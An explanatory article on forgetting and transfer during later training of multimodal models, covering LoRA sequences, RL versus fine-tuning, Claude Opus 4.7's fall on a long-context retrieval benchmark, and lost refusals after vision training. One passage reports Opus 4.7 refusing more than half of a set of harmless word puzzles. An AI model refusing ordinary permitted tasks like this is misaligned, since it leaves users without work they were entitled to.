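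The final text run restored English in both sequences, and the model learned each new target about as well as it would have from scratch. But it lost some or all of its gains on the first target. Welsh perplexity returned to its starting level, and perplexity on medical abstracts, which had fallen from 12.8 to 8.67 in training, ended at 10.91. Some of the remaining improvement on medical abstracts may come from the Welsh run, because training on Welsh alone lowered that perplexity to 12.07.

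Each run restarted at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which alone could have caused the collapse. Colasurdo and colleagues therefore repeated the anime run of the first sequence at a fifth of that rate. Welsh perplexity still rose to 669. They conclude that running the stages in sequence causes the collapse and that the learning rate determines how severe it is.

The model also failed to learn the style in the slower run. The distance between its pictures and real anime images was 0.237 before fine-tuning, 0.132 after the run at the full learning rate, and 0.26 after the run at the lower rate. In the ImageNet study, by contrast, a lower rate had prevented forgetting while barely reducing learning.

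It remains unclear why the same image run is harmless at first and destructive later. One possible reason lies in how LoRA starts. If a training step changes B by δB and A by δA, then the adapter's product BA changes by

B δA + δB A + δB δA.

A new adapter normally starts with B equal to zero, so the first term is zero. After the Welsh run, B holds what the model learned about text, so image training that changes A also changes how the adapter affects text. Nobody has tested this explanation. Colasurdo and colleagues suggest two experiments that would help test it: merging each finished adapter into the model before the next run, or starting from a random nonzero adapter.

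The evidence comes from a single model, and most runs weren't repeated. The repeated anime run in the second sequence also destroyed the model's English, with a perplexity of about 1,679, so the collapse wasn't due to chance. But the middle run always trained the model to produce images, so the sequences can't separate the effect of changing the output type from that of training the same adapter again. Janus-Pro also has separate encoders for reading and generating images, so models that share all their weights may behave differently.

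### Anchoring the untrained output

The loss in these runs had two parts:

loss = error on the training data + λ_text D_text + λ_image D_image.

Each D is the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the model being trained and those of the original model for one kind of output, averaged over positions. The objective behind DPO also measures drift with KL divergence. The training program gets the original model's predictions by switching the adapter off. Each λ sets the weight of its penalty.

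In an invented example, the original model gives a line break a probability of 0.01 and all other tokens a combined 0.99. The new model gives the line break 0.84 and the other tokens a combined 0.16, split among them in the same proportions as before. The divergence is 0.84 log(84) + 0.16 log(0.16/0.99), or about 3.4. The divergence is zero if the predictions haven't changed.

In the main sequences, λ was 0.5 for the output being trained and zero for the other. During the anime run, the loss therefore limited changes to the image predictions but not to the text predictions. The constrained run described earlier, which kept English perplexity at 13.53, set λ_text to 1. The model learned the anime style about as well (0.134 against 0.132). The penalty was some 300 times smaller than the error on the image data, but nothing else in the loss acted on the text output.

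Welsh perplexity, however, ended at 168.8, far better than 4,634 but still four times the original model's 40.7. The penalty used English passages to pull the model towards the original, which had never learned Welsh. A higher λ_text would only have pulled it closer to a model without that skill.

To protect Welsh, a developer could use the checkpoint from the end of the Welsh run as the reference, ideally comparing predictions on Welsh text. Colasurdo and colleagues did not test this, but Zhu and colleagues did something similar in their five-task sequence. They penalized differences between the model's predictions and the previous checkpoint's on each new task's data. When they trained only the feed-forward networks, the average on the other benchmarks ended at 75.9 with the penalty and 72.8 without it. With the penalty, accuracy at reading text fell by 0.9 points after the clock stage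 instead of 5.8, but the model learned clocks less well, reaching 67.8% instead of 74.0%.

### Sequences that held up better

Li and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on five tasks in a row: satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and no examples from earlier tasks mixed in, accuracy on satellite images was 77.1% right after training on them and 79.1% after all five tasks. Training a new LoRA adapter for each task and merging it into the model afterwards worked nearly as well. In the benchmark developers' results, accuracy with ordinary LoRA fell from 80.7% to 26.8%.

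This fits the idea that reusing an old adapter is part of the problem on Janus-Pro, but a more basic difference between the sequences is that all five of these tasks train the text output, so no stage leaves it unconstrained. The final tests also covered only the five tasks, so they show that the model kept what it had just learned, but not whether it kept its general abilities.

Even when every task produces text, one training stage can appear to wipe out a skill. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained four models that both read and generate images on six question-answering tasks and one captioning task. Janus-Pro scored 84.8% on MMBench before any training and 17.5% after the captioning stage, but later recovered to within 0.6% of its highest score. Chameleon, which shares all its weights between text and images, fell from 37.6% to 20.7% and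 then rose to 63.4%.

Both low scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the models were probably writing captions instead of choosing an answer. Later training on questions would then have restored the expected answer format, as in the counting experiment. But Janus-Pro's score on MMMU, which was 32.2% before any training, kept falling, from 24.9% to 15.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that captioning harmed its ability to follow instructions. They did not measure number or caption bias directly, and their results don't explain why one multiple-choice test recovered and the other did not.

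Skills from recent training were again the easiest to lose. As the models learned to draw 19 particular subjects one after another, from a few pictures each, a score for how well pictures of the first subject matched their descriptions fell by 84% to 90%. By contrast, training on the seven reading tasks lowered the same kind of score for ordinary pictures by at most 5.8 points out of 100. Janus-Pro showed a similar pattern when it lost Welsh but recovered English.

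Separating the weights for different outputs prevents some of this damage. Training on the 19 subjects after the reading tasks lowered Chameleon's scores on those tasks by 3.6 points on average. BAGEL's scores did not change, because its image training updated only the weights used to generate images. But this separation did not protect BAGEL's ability to draw the first subject, because training on each later subject updated the same image weights.

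Janus-Pro also lost almost nothing on the reading tasks in this experiment, although it shares its backbone between outputs and the image training came last. This is hard to reconcile with its collapse after the anime run. Wang and colleagues' tests included written captions, so they would probably have exposed a model that could produce only blank lines. For the image training, the team used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, half the lower rate in the anime experiment, and added unrelated samples to keep training stable. Either difference could explain the better result, but neither team varied both on the same training sequence.

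## Reinforcement learning on text that improved results on images

The AI company Mistral used reinforcement learning (RL) on text alone to train a model that also accepts images, and the model's scores on most image benchmarks rose. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's technical report, calls this a "free lunch", although a model can score higher on an image benchmark without getting better at perceiving images. In other experiments, RL did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but many of them used a much lower learning rate for RL.

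### Text-only training in Magistral

The starting checkpoint, Mistral Medium 3, already had a vision encoder. Mistral trained it on text problems from a filtered collection of about 38,000 maths problems and 35,000 programming problems. A program checked the final answer to each maths problem and ran the code for each programming problem. A response received a reward of 0.1 for using the required format and another 0.9 for being correct, with small adjustments for length and for keeping to one language.

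These are the scores before and after training. The starting scores on images come from subtracting the reported gains.

| Benchmark | Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Text | 26.8 | 73.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | Text | 29.1 | 59.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Text | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| MMMU | Text and images | about 65 | 70 |
| MMMU-Pro Standard | Text and images | 53.5 | 57.9 |
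| MMMU-Pro Vision | Question inside the image | about 40 | 52.1 |

MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU with up to ten answer options. Mistral also tested on MathVista but doesn't report a gain for it. It reports no regression on "most" benchmarks, so if any score fell, it was probably the one on MathVista. Assuming the usual 900 questions, the gain on MMMU is a little over two standard errors. The gain on MMMU-Pro Vision is far too large to be due to chance.

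After training, the model wrote out long reasoning before answering image questions as well as text ones, which probably explains much of the improvement. According to Mistral, the largest gains came on scientific questions that require reasoning in text. In one example, the model had to explain why a leaf's veins had crinkled. It used little from the picture beyond the crinkling and some discoloration, then ruled out bacteria, fungi and water moulds using general knowledge of their symptoms.

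The habit of writing at length also carried over between subjects. In a smaller 24-billion-parameter model, RL on maths alone raised the programming score from 22.7 to 38.3, and RL on code alone raised the score on AIME, a maths test, from 32.2 to 49.7. The habit may also explain why the biggest image gain came on questions printed inside the picture, since the model can copy out the question and then solve it as text.

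### Visual training in Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes transfer in the other direction. The model first went through supervised fine-tuning on text alone, which taught it to handle images by writing Python code. It still ignored images at times, so the Kimi team added RL on three groups of tasks that require them: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving maths and science problems that depend on a picture. Its scores on text benchmarks rose:

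| Text benchmark | Before visual RL | After visual RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions and LongBench v2 has 503, so those gains could be noise, since they amount to only about four and eleven questions respectively. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so its 1.7-point gain is unlikely to be chance. Together, the results are good evidence that visual RL did not harm these text skills.

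These gains on text questions are weaker evidence that vision itself helped. The Kimi team suggests that visual RL made the model more certain when counting or extracting information, which some text questions also require. But science problems with pictures also train scientific reasoning, and a model fresh from supervised fine-tuning might have gained as much from the same amount of RL on text. A matching text-only run would separate the two explanations. For the released model, the team mixed text and image prompts throughout RL and grouped tasks by ability, such as coding or reasoning, rather than by input type.

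### Why a model's own answers may do less damage

With π(y|x) again standing for the probability of answer y to prompt x, the two methods' losses on one answer are

supervised: −log π(y|x), with y from a fixed dataset;

RL: −A(x, y) log π(y|x), with y written by the model itself.

The advantage A is the answer's reward compared with the average reward for the same prompt. RL makes answers above that average more likely and those below it less likely. It can only reinforce answers the model sometimes produces, whereas a dataset can contain answers the model would almost never write.

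In an invented example, a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, the same answer in different words with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If the dataset always uses the second wording, supervised fine-tuning pushes that wording's probability towards 1. Among models that always answer correctly, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the original keeps the two wordings in their original 3:1 ratio, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its divergence is log(1/0.4), or 0.92, compared with log(1/0.1), or 2.30, for the model that uses only the second wording.

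Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the solutions to a new task, RL tends towards the one closest to the original model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter text model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, running RL and supervised fine-tuning dozens of times each at different settings. At similar scores on the new task, RL left performance on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's prompts, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

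To test why RL caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. They could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's original predictions, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers used in training, not from RL itself.

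*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers, not to the RL algorithm. But it found that supervised fine-tuning on answers the model wrote before training began still caused severe forgetting, which fits the theory poorly because such answers should change the model very little. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting.

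Closeness to the original model can't be the whole explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the change in a model's outputs did not fully predict what it forgot. Mistral trained without the usual KL penalty, partly because the model drifted far from the original even with it, yet most of the image scores held up. Staying close would at best preserve those scores, so the gains must have another cause, such as the shared habit of reasoning at length.

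RL can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual maths and coding problems through training and finds lasting declines in performance on some of them. Replaying earlier material reduced these declines.

### Forgetting at similar jigsaw accuracy

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, compared the methods on a task that Qwen2.5-VL could not do at all. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them and asked the model for the original order. One model learned through RL. Three others learned through supervised fine-tuning, on bare answers, on reasoning written by GPT-4o, or on correct responses collected during the RL run. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version:

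| Test | Before | RL | Bare answers | GPT-4o reasoning | Responses from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaws | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| RefCOCO (locating objects) | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| DocVQA (reading documents) | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| MMStar | 62.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| POPE | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |
| MMMU | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |

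RL preserved the older skills almost completely, but it took 27,360 steps, compared with 400 for training on answers alone. The worst losses in the table are partly due to answers in the wrong format, since 0.0 on MMStar and 16.3 on POPE are far below what guessing would give. The jigsaw answers were lists of digits, and the team found the heaviest losses on tasks with similar outputs.

Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while RL used 10⁻⁶. In the ImageNet experiment, the same tenfold reduction removed nearly all of the forgetting, so comparing RL with supervised fine-tuning is not a fair test of the methods. Comparing the supervised runs with each other is more informative because they shared a default learning rate. Training on responses from RL lowered the RefCOCO score by 8.6 points, while training on GPT-4o's reasoning lowered it by 37.5, at nearly the same jigsaw accuracy.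 The choice of training responses clearly mattered, but the learning rate could explain the remaining gap between RL and supervised fine-tuning on RL's responses.

In a longer experiment, Lai, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven image tasks in a row (*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, 2025). Its MMMU score fell from 52.1 to 40.1 with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 54.2 with RL, but the learning rates again differed by a factor of ten, so this comparison has the same problem. They attribute RL's stability to the prompts it learns from. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the prompt has almost no effect, so training concentrates on prompts the model can sometimes answer correctly.

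*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) criticises comparisons that use fixed settings or choose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. It tunes each method for both learning and retention, and concludes in its subtitle that "SFT Forgets Far Less than You Think". This criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from many settings, as long as those settings included low enough learning rates.

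### Training on image questions without the images

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains on an image benchmark require learning from images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems for 100 steps, with the vision encoder frozen. The four training conditions used the same questions and rewards and differed only in what accompanied each question. They then evaluated every model on the same test with real diagrams, on which the original model scored 17.5%.

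| Shown during training | Gain in points | Share of the gain with real images |
|---|---|---|
| The real diagram | 23.8 | 100% |
| A text description of the diagram | 17.1 | 72% |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% |
| A plain grey picture | 12.5 | 52% |

A model trained without diagrams still achieved over half the gain of one trained with them. At 7 billion parameters, training with grey pictures instead of diagrams achieved 78% of the gain. Learning the answer format doesn't explain this, because the shares were almost the same on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. The trained models still needed the diagrams at test time, and without them no training condition gained more than 5 points. RL had apparently improved how the models used information they could already extract from an image.

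Ye and colleagues then tested two visual skills separately, using pairs of pictures that differed in one fact. The question was the same for both pictures but the correct answer changed, and the model had to get both right, so a model that ignored the pictures would score zero. When an arrow marked the point to read, training with real diagrams raised accuracy by 14.3 points, and training with grey pictures raised it by 13.8. When the model had to find a named point itself, real diagrams raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points on this task with real diagrams, so larger models may learn somewhat more from the images.

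Longer training even reduced the smaller model's ability to locate points. After 400 steps with real diagrams and a trainable vision encoder, two runs scored 43.6% and 45.3% on the geometry benchmark, up from 17.5%. Their accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%, a loss that a developer tracking only the benchmark would have missed.

Part of the problem is that models can answer many image questions without the image. The team measures this as

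(accuracy without the image − c) / (accuracy with the image − c),

where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. On BLINK, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without, and guessing would give 37.7%. Its ratio is therefore 0.27. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, the ratio is 0.66, so a higher MathVerse score says much less about vision.

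RL did teach visual search when the reward depended on it. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on plots with questions that asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point without naming that point. Accuracy on more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with grey pictures produced essentially none of the gain after 30 steps. Keeping the images but adding a caption that contained the answer cut the gain from 32.3 points to 12.0.

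Training on the plots alone also reduced accuracy on a broad set of ordinary image questions, from 50.9% to 41.9% after 30 steps. With a mix of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions, accuracy was 51.9%, and the training still produced over 80% of the gain in visual search.

### Separating perception from reasoning

Mistral's results don't show how much of the gain on MMMU came from better reasoning and how much from better perception. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that can separate the two. It has 926 geometry problems, each with a diagram and a text description containing the same facts. Short questions also check whether the model can read each fact from the diagram. A model that solves the text version but misreads the diagram has made a perception error, while one that reads every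 fact correctly but fails the text version has made a reasoning error. Sometimes a model passes both tests and still fails the original problem, which suggests it has trouble combining the two skills.

Supervised fine-tuning on text mainly improved results on the text versions, and RL with images then improved results on both the text and image versions. The text stage also made models better at reading diagrams, although it contained no diagrams. Chung and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to recheck their first impressions. Words such as "Wait" appeared more often in answers that training had corrected than in answers that were already right before training. But the questions with corrected answers were probably harder, and harder questions may prompt more rechecking regardless of training.

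Training with images also changed the text performance of some models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to different drawings of one problem.

| Model and training | Text version | Diagram version | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| VL-Rethinker, RL with images | 41.1 | 35.7 | 37.3 |
| Vision-R1, supervised fine-tuning with images | 35.2 | 26.8 | 21.1 |
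| Vision-R1, then RL with images | 48.6 | 36.0 | 39.4 |

Vision-R1 ended 9.7 points above the original model on text but only 2.8 points above it on diagrams, although both of its training stages used images. This fits the Kimi result and suggests that much of what models learn from RL is reasoning that applies to any input type. VL-Rethinker's smaller gains could be noise. The models also differ in training data and settings, so the table can't show that the training method alone caused the differences.

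### Speech

Better reasoning on text may not carry over to spoken questions as readily. Qwen3.5-Omni needed a separate training stage for them. The image experiments also suggest that adding recordings to the training data may not be enough. If a transcript contains everything needed for the answer, RL can reward a model that learns nothing new about sound. Ye and colleagues propose audio tasks that depend on information missing from the transcript, which could be a speaker's tone of voice.

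## Claude Opus 4.7: better coding and vision, weaker long-input retrieval

Most of the experiments so far used open models, which researchers could retrain and test. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, is a commercial model with private weights. It did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at programming and reading figures, but much worse on a test of retrieval from long inputs. Anthropic published the low scores and then stopped reporting the test.

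### Gains in code and figures, losses in search

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report of test results, with each major model. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) lists scores from the Opus 4.7 card, including several from tests on which the older model did better. *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the scores on FigQA, which asks about figures in biology papers.

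| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 80.8 | 87.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming) | 53.4 | 64.3 |
| FigQA, without tools | 59.3 | 78.6 |
| FigQA, with tools | 76.7 | 86.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (compiling lists from the web) | 91.3 | 89.1 |
| MRCR v2, eight items, 256,000 tokens | 91.9 | 59.2 |
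| MRCR v2, eight items, one million tokens | 78.3 | 32.2 |

Two other cards confirm the main figures. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) has the same MRCR scores for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) has the same SWE-bench Verified score for Opus 4.7.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, so the newer model solved about 34 more of them, a gain of roughly three standard errors. In its launch post, Anthropic says the margin holds after excluding problems that showed signs of memorisation.

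The gain on FigQA took the model past the human expert score of 77%, even without tools. Training may not account for all of this gain, because Anthropic attributes the result to higher image resolution. Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, with more than three times as many total pixels as earlier Claude models accepted. The improvement was also uneven. Latent Space's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) reports a test by LlamaIndex, a company that makes document-processing software, in which the score for reading charts rose from 13.5% to 55.8% while the score for page layout fell from 16.5% to 14.0%.

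The MRCR losses are much larger than the other losses. At 256,000 tokens, the score fell from well above the 79.3% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to well below it. This 32.7-point fall would be about four standard errors even if the test had only 50 prompts. A table from Google lists Opus 4.7 at 59.3% at 128,000 tokens, but unless the settings match, comparing that figure with the 256,000-token score can't show how the model's score changes with length.

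### What MRCR and GraphWalks ask of a model

MRCR stands for multi-round co-reference resolution. The model receives a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem on a given topic, and gets a different answer each time. It then has to reproduce one of those answers, such as the fourth. In the hardest version, which Anthropic used, the request appears eight times. The score is the similarity between the model's output and the correct answer, averaged over prompts. The difficulty is in telling the eight answers apart and keeping track of their order, rather than in finding one on the right topic.

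The stated lengths are upper limits. Prompts in the 256,000-token group have between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and those in the million-token group have between 524,000 and 1,024,000.

GraphWalks fills the input with a network of points connected by arrows, where each point's name is a meaningless string of letters and digits. In one type of question, the model must find every point exactly N steps from a given start (a breadth-first search, or BFS). In the other, it must find the parents of a given point, which are all the points with an arrow to it.

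For example, suppose the arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→E. The only point exactly two steps from A is D, and the parents of D are B and C. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the listed points that are right) with recall (the share of the right points that are listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that named only B as a parent of D would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67.

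A parents question is mostly retrieval, because the model has to find every arrow that ends at one point. BFS adds reasoning, because each search determines what the model looks for next. Neither task requires the model to tell near-identical passages apart by their order, as MRCR does, so a model could improve on GraphWalks and get worse at MRCR.

### The case for dropping MRCR

When users pointed out the fall, Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied on X that the company had been phasing MRCR out and had kept it in the card "for scientific honesty". He objected that the test uses many distractors to trick the model, "which isn't how people actually use long context". He wrote that Anthropic cared more about applied long-input skills than about finding hidden items, and that GraphWalks was a better signal of those skills. He added that the model had done very well on long-context code in internal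 use.

This argument has considerable merit. A programmer who asks a model to trace a bug through a large codebase needs it to follow references from file to file, which resembles a walk through a graph. Few people need a model to repeat the fourth of eight similar poems word for word. Anthropic had also reported both tests in the Opus 4.6 card in February, so it did not pick GraphWalks after seeing its new model do well on it. It had already left MRCR out of the card for Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it announced a week before Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public over safety concerns.

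The GraphWalks scores also rose. Cherny cited an increase from 38.7% to 58.6% on BFS. Each of these figures is an average over 100 problems of about 256,000 tokens and 100 of about a million, which Anthropic later reported separately:

| GraphWalks (F1) | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256,000 tokens | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| BFS, one million tokens | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
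| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Parents, one million tokens | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

Both BFS gains from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 are larger than chance would readily explain. On parents, the part of GraphWalks closest to plain retrieval, Opus 4.7 scored 1.8 points lower at the shorter length and 8.0 points higher at the longer one. With 100 problems each, neither change is distinguishable from noise. GraphWalks is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.7 improved at reasoning over long inputs, but weak evidence about whether its retrieval improved.

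Cherny's complaint about realism also applies to GraphWalks, since users don't fill prompts with a million tokens of random strings. But distractors do occur in ordinary work. A long contract negotiation can produce eight drafts of one clause, and a long programming session eight versions of one function. To recall the fourth draft when a user asks for it, a model needs roughly the skill that MRCR tests.

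The timing also invites suspicion. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic had cited MRCR when describing that model as state of the art at understanding long inputs. *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope* (2026) reports that the model scored 76% at a million tokens, against 18.5% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5, and that Anthropic called this a qualitative advance. If MRCR was a sound basis for that claim in February, it is hard to see why a lower score in April should count for so little. MRCR's omission from the Mythos Preview card only partly answers this, because Anthropic probably already knew Opus 4.7's score a week before its release.

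Anthropic also disclosed the weaker retrieval less prominently than it praised the model. In the text of the launch post, it calls Opus 4.7 "a direct upgrade" and quotes a customer who found its long-context performance the most consistent of any model tested, but it doesn't mention MRCR. A developer whose product depends on picking the right passage from a long record would have had to read the system card to learn about the decline.

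### Thinking time, tokenizer or training

Mowshowitz attributes the fall to a change in how long the model reasons before it answers. Opus 4.6 got its published MRCR scores with a reasoning budget of up to 64,000 tokens. Opus 4.7 no longer accepts a fixed budget and uses adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long to reason, guided by an effort setting.

But Opus 4.6 could also use adaptive thinking. With it, at the highest effort setting, the model scored 93.0% at 256,000 tokens and 76.0% at a million, about the same as with the fixed budget. Adaptive thinking therefore doesn't lower MRCR scores in itself. The explanation could still hold, but only if Opus 4.7 thinks much less than Opus 4.6 did on these prompts. This is possible because an MRCR question looks like a simple lookup, while a GraphWalks question looks like a puzzle. A model that thinks more on problems that look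 hard might do worse on MRCR and better on GraphWalks. But since models learn when to think during training, this would itself be a training effect.

The second possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The new one produces 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text, so Opus 4.7 may have read longer inputs. A rough calculation suggests this matters little at 256,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 lost 13.6 points when prompts became four times as long, or 6.8 points per doubling. A 35% increase is 0.43 of a doubling, which would account for about 3 of the 32.7 points by which the score fell.

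It could matter more at a million tokens, where a 35% increase would push many prompts past the context window. Some prompts already exceeded the window for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic used an internal setting to run them. However, the longest GraphWalks problems also exceed the window, and Opus 4.7's scores on those went up.

A third possibility is that Anthropic's training favoured other things. Practice on long programming tasks may have changed weights that the model also used to tell similar passages apart. Training can improve one long-input skill and weaken another, as when retrieval improved and counting got worse in the Qwen2.5-VL experiment. Alternatively, the model may have become less willing to do tedious work. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz describes it as less engaged by "pointless brainteasers and needle-in-haystack searches". In another test he cites, Opus 4.7 refused more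 than half of a set of word puzzles and scored 90.9% on those it answered, compared with 94.7% for Opus 4.6. The refusals would fit a loss of willingness, but nobody has shown that the same thing happened on MRCR.

Latent Space reported that some outside researchers took the new tokenizer as a sign that Opus 4.7 had a new base model, or suspected that Anthropic had distilled it from Mythos. If either is right, the two versions differ in much more than post-training, and no single training stage caused the fall in long-input retrieval.

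Published scores can't settle this, because the model and the test conditions changed together. For example, the Opus 4.7 card reported that Opus 4.7 scored 2.2 points below Opus 4.6 on DeepSearchQA. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reran the test with a limit of a million tokens and without letting the models summarise their earlier work to free up space. Opus 4.7 then scored 89.4%, slightly above Opus 4.6 at 88.7%. Different test conditions are unlikely to eliminate an MRCR gap of more than 30 points, but they could shrink it.

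The most useful test would give both models the same MRCR texts and have them reason for the same number of tokens. If Opus 4.7 then scored close to 90%, too little thinking would explain the fall. If it stayed near 59%, the model itself would have become worse at the task. Anthropic could presumably run this test by forcing Opus 4.7 to think for longer. Outsiders could instead record how many tokens Opus 4.7 uses on each prompt and cap Opus 4.6 at about that number. A sharp drop in the older model's score would point to thinking time. Neither version would show which training stage caused a real loss, since that requires the checkpoints from before and after each stage.

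### What the later system cards measured

The card for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, reports GraphWalks and leaves out MRCR, as Cherny had said future cards would. GraphWalks scores improved on all four parts, most at a million tokens. The gain on the parents task suggests that retrieval itself got better, at least when the model has to find every match and the order doesn't matter.

BFS comparisons with other companies' models need more care because Anthropic changed the test. It clarified the questions' ambiguous wording and corrected the scoring for questions whose right answer is that no points qualify. An empty answer to such a question now scores 1 instead of 0. The card takes GPT-5.5's results from OpenAI, which may have used the original wording and scoring.

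Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026), published on 24 July, drops GraphWalks as well. The only benchmark in its long-context section is ProgramBench, which gives the model a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write code that behaves the same way. The Opus 4.8 card had reported ProgramBench separately from its long-context results. Anthropic now calls it a strong measure of long-context coding because the work can fill the whole million-token window and resembles what customers do.

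Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one session and 93% after five, compared with 80% and 90% for Opus 4.8. These scores are weak evidence about retrieval. Each new session starts with an empty context window and the code written so far, so the rise from 83% to 93% comes partly from not having to keep everything in one long input. A model that is better at coding would also score higher, even if it handled long inputs no better. And a model that fails to recall something it read 500,000 tokens earlier can often open the file again.

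Anthropic switched the long-context benchmark it reported from MRCR to GraphWalks to ProgramBench in about five months, and each switch removed a direct comparison with earlier models. Opus 4.8 clearly improved on Opus 4.7 at searching graphs. Neither the Opus 4.8 card nor the Opus 5 card shows whether Anthropic's models regained the ability to pick the right passage out of eight similar ones.

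## Refusals after a text model is trained to see

Later training can weaken a model's refusals just as it can weaken retrieval or reading. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-Chat 7B, a text model from Meta already trained to refuse harmful requests. After they trained it to accept images, it complied with such requests far more often, even when they were plain text.

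### Llama-2-Chat before and after vision training

The training followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. The first stage trained only the small network between the vision encoder and the language model, using captioned images. The second stage trained both that network and the whole language model on questions and answers about images. Before training, Lee and colleagues screened the text with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and the images with an explicit-content detector, and discarded everything that either flagged.

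Llama Guard 3 also classified the model's answers. The violation rate is the share of test prompts for which a model produces content its safety policy forbids. XSTest measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Test | Before vision training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, SorryBench (text) | 6.5 | 26.2 |
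| Violations, WildJailbreak (text) | 10.9 | 58.1 |
| Violations, text average | 10.4 | 54.4 |
| Violations, average of three image tests | – | 96.2 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest (text) | 68.0 | 19.6 |
| Accuracy, seven language benchmarks | 51.4 | 51.4 |

WildJailbreak, a large set of adversarial requests, makes up almost nine tenths of the text average. On SorryBench, the violation rate quadrupled, but only to about a quarter. The 96.2% on image tests has no baseline because the original model could not accept images. The finished model hardly ever refused on those tests, but this does not show that it lost an ability to refuse.

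Removing harmful training data evidently did not prevent the loss of refusals. The main results include no matching run on unfiltered data, so they don't show whether the filters helped. A likely reason is that ordinary image data pair questions with answers and contain hardly any refusals, so training on them rewards compliance whatever the data contain.

The model kept most of its other language abilities. It gained 2.9 points on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and lost 2.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A developer who checked only these kinds of benchmarks would have concluded that vision training had not harmed the model's performance on text.

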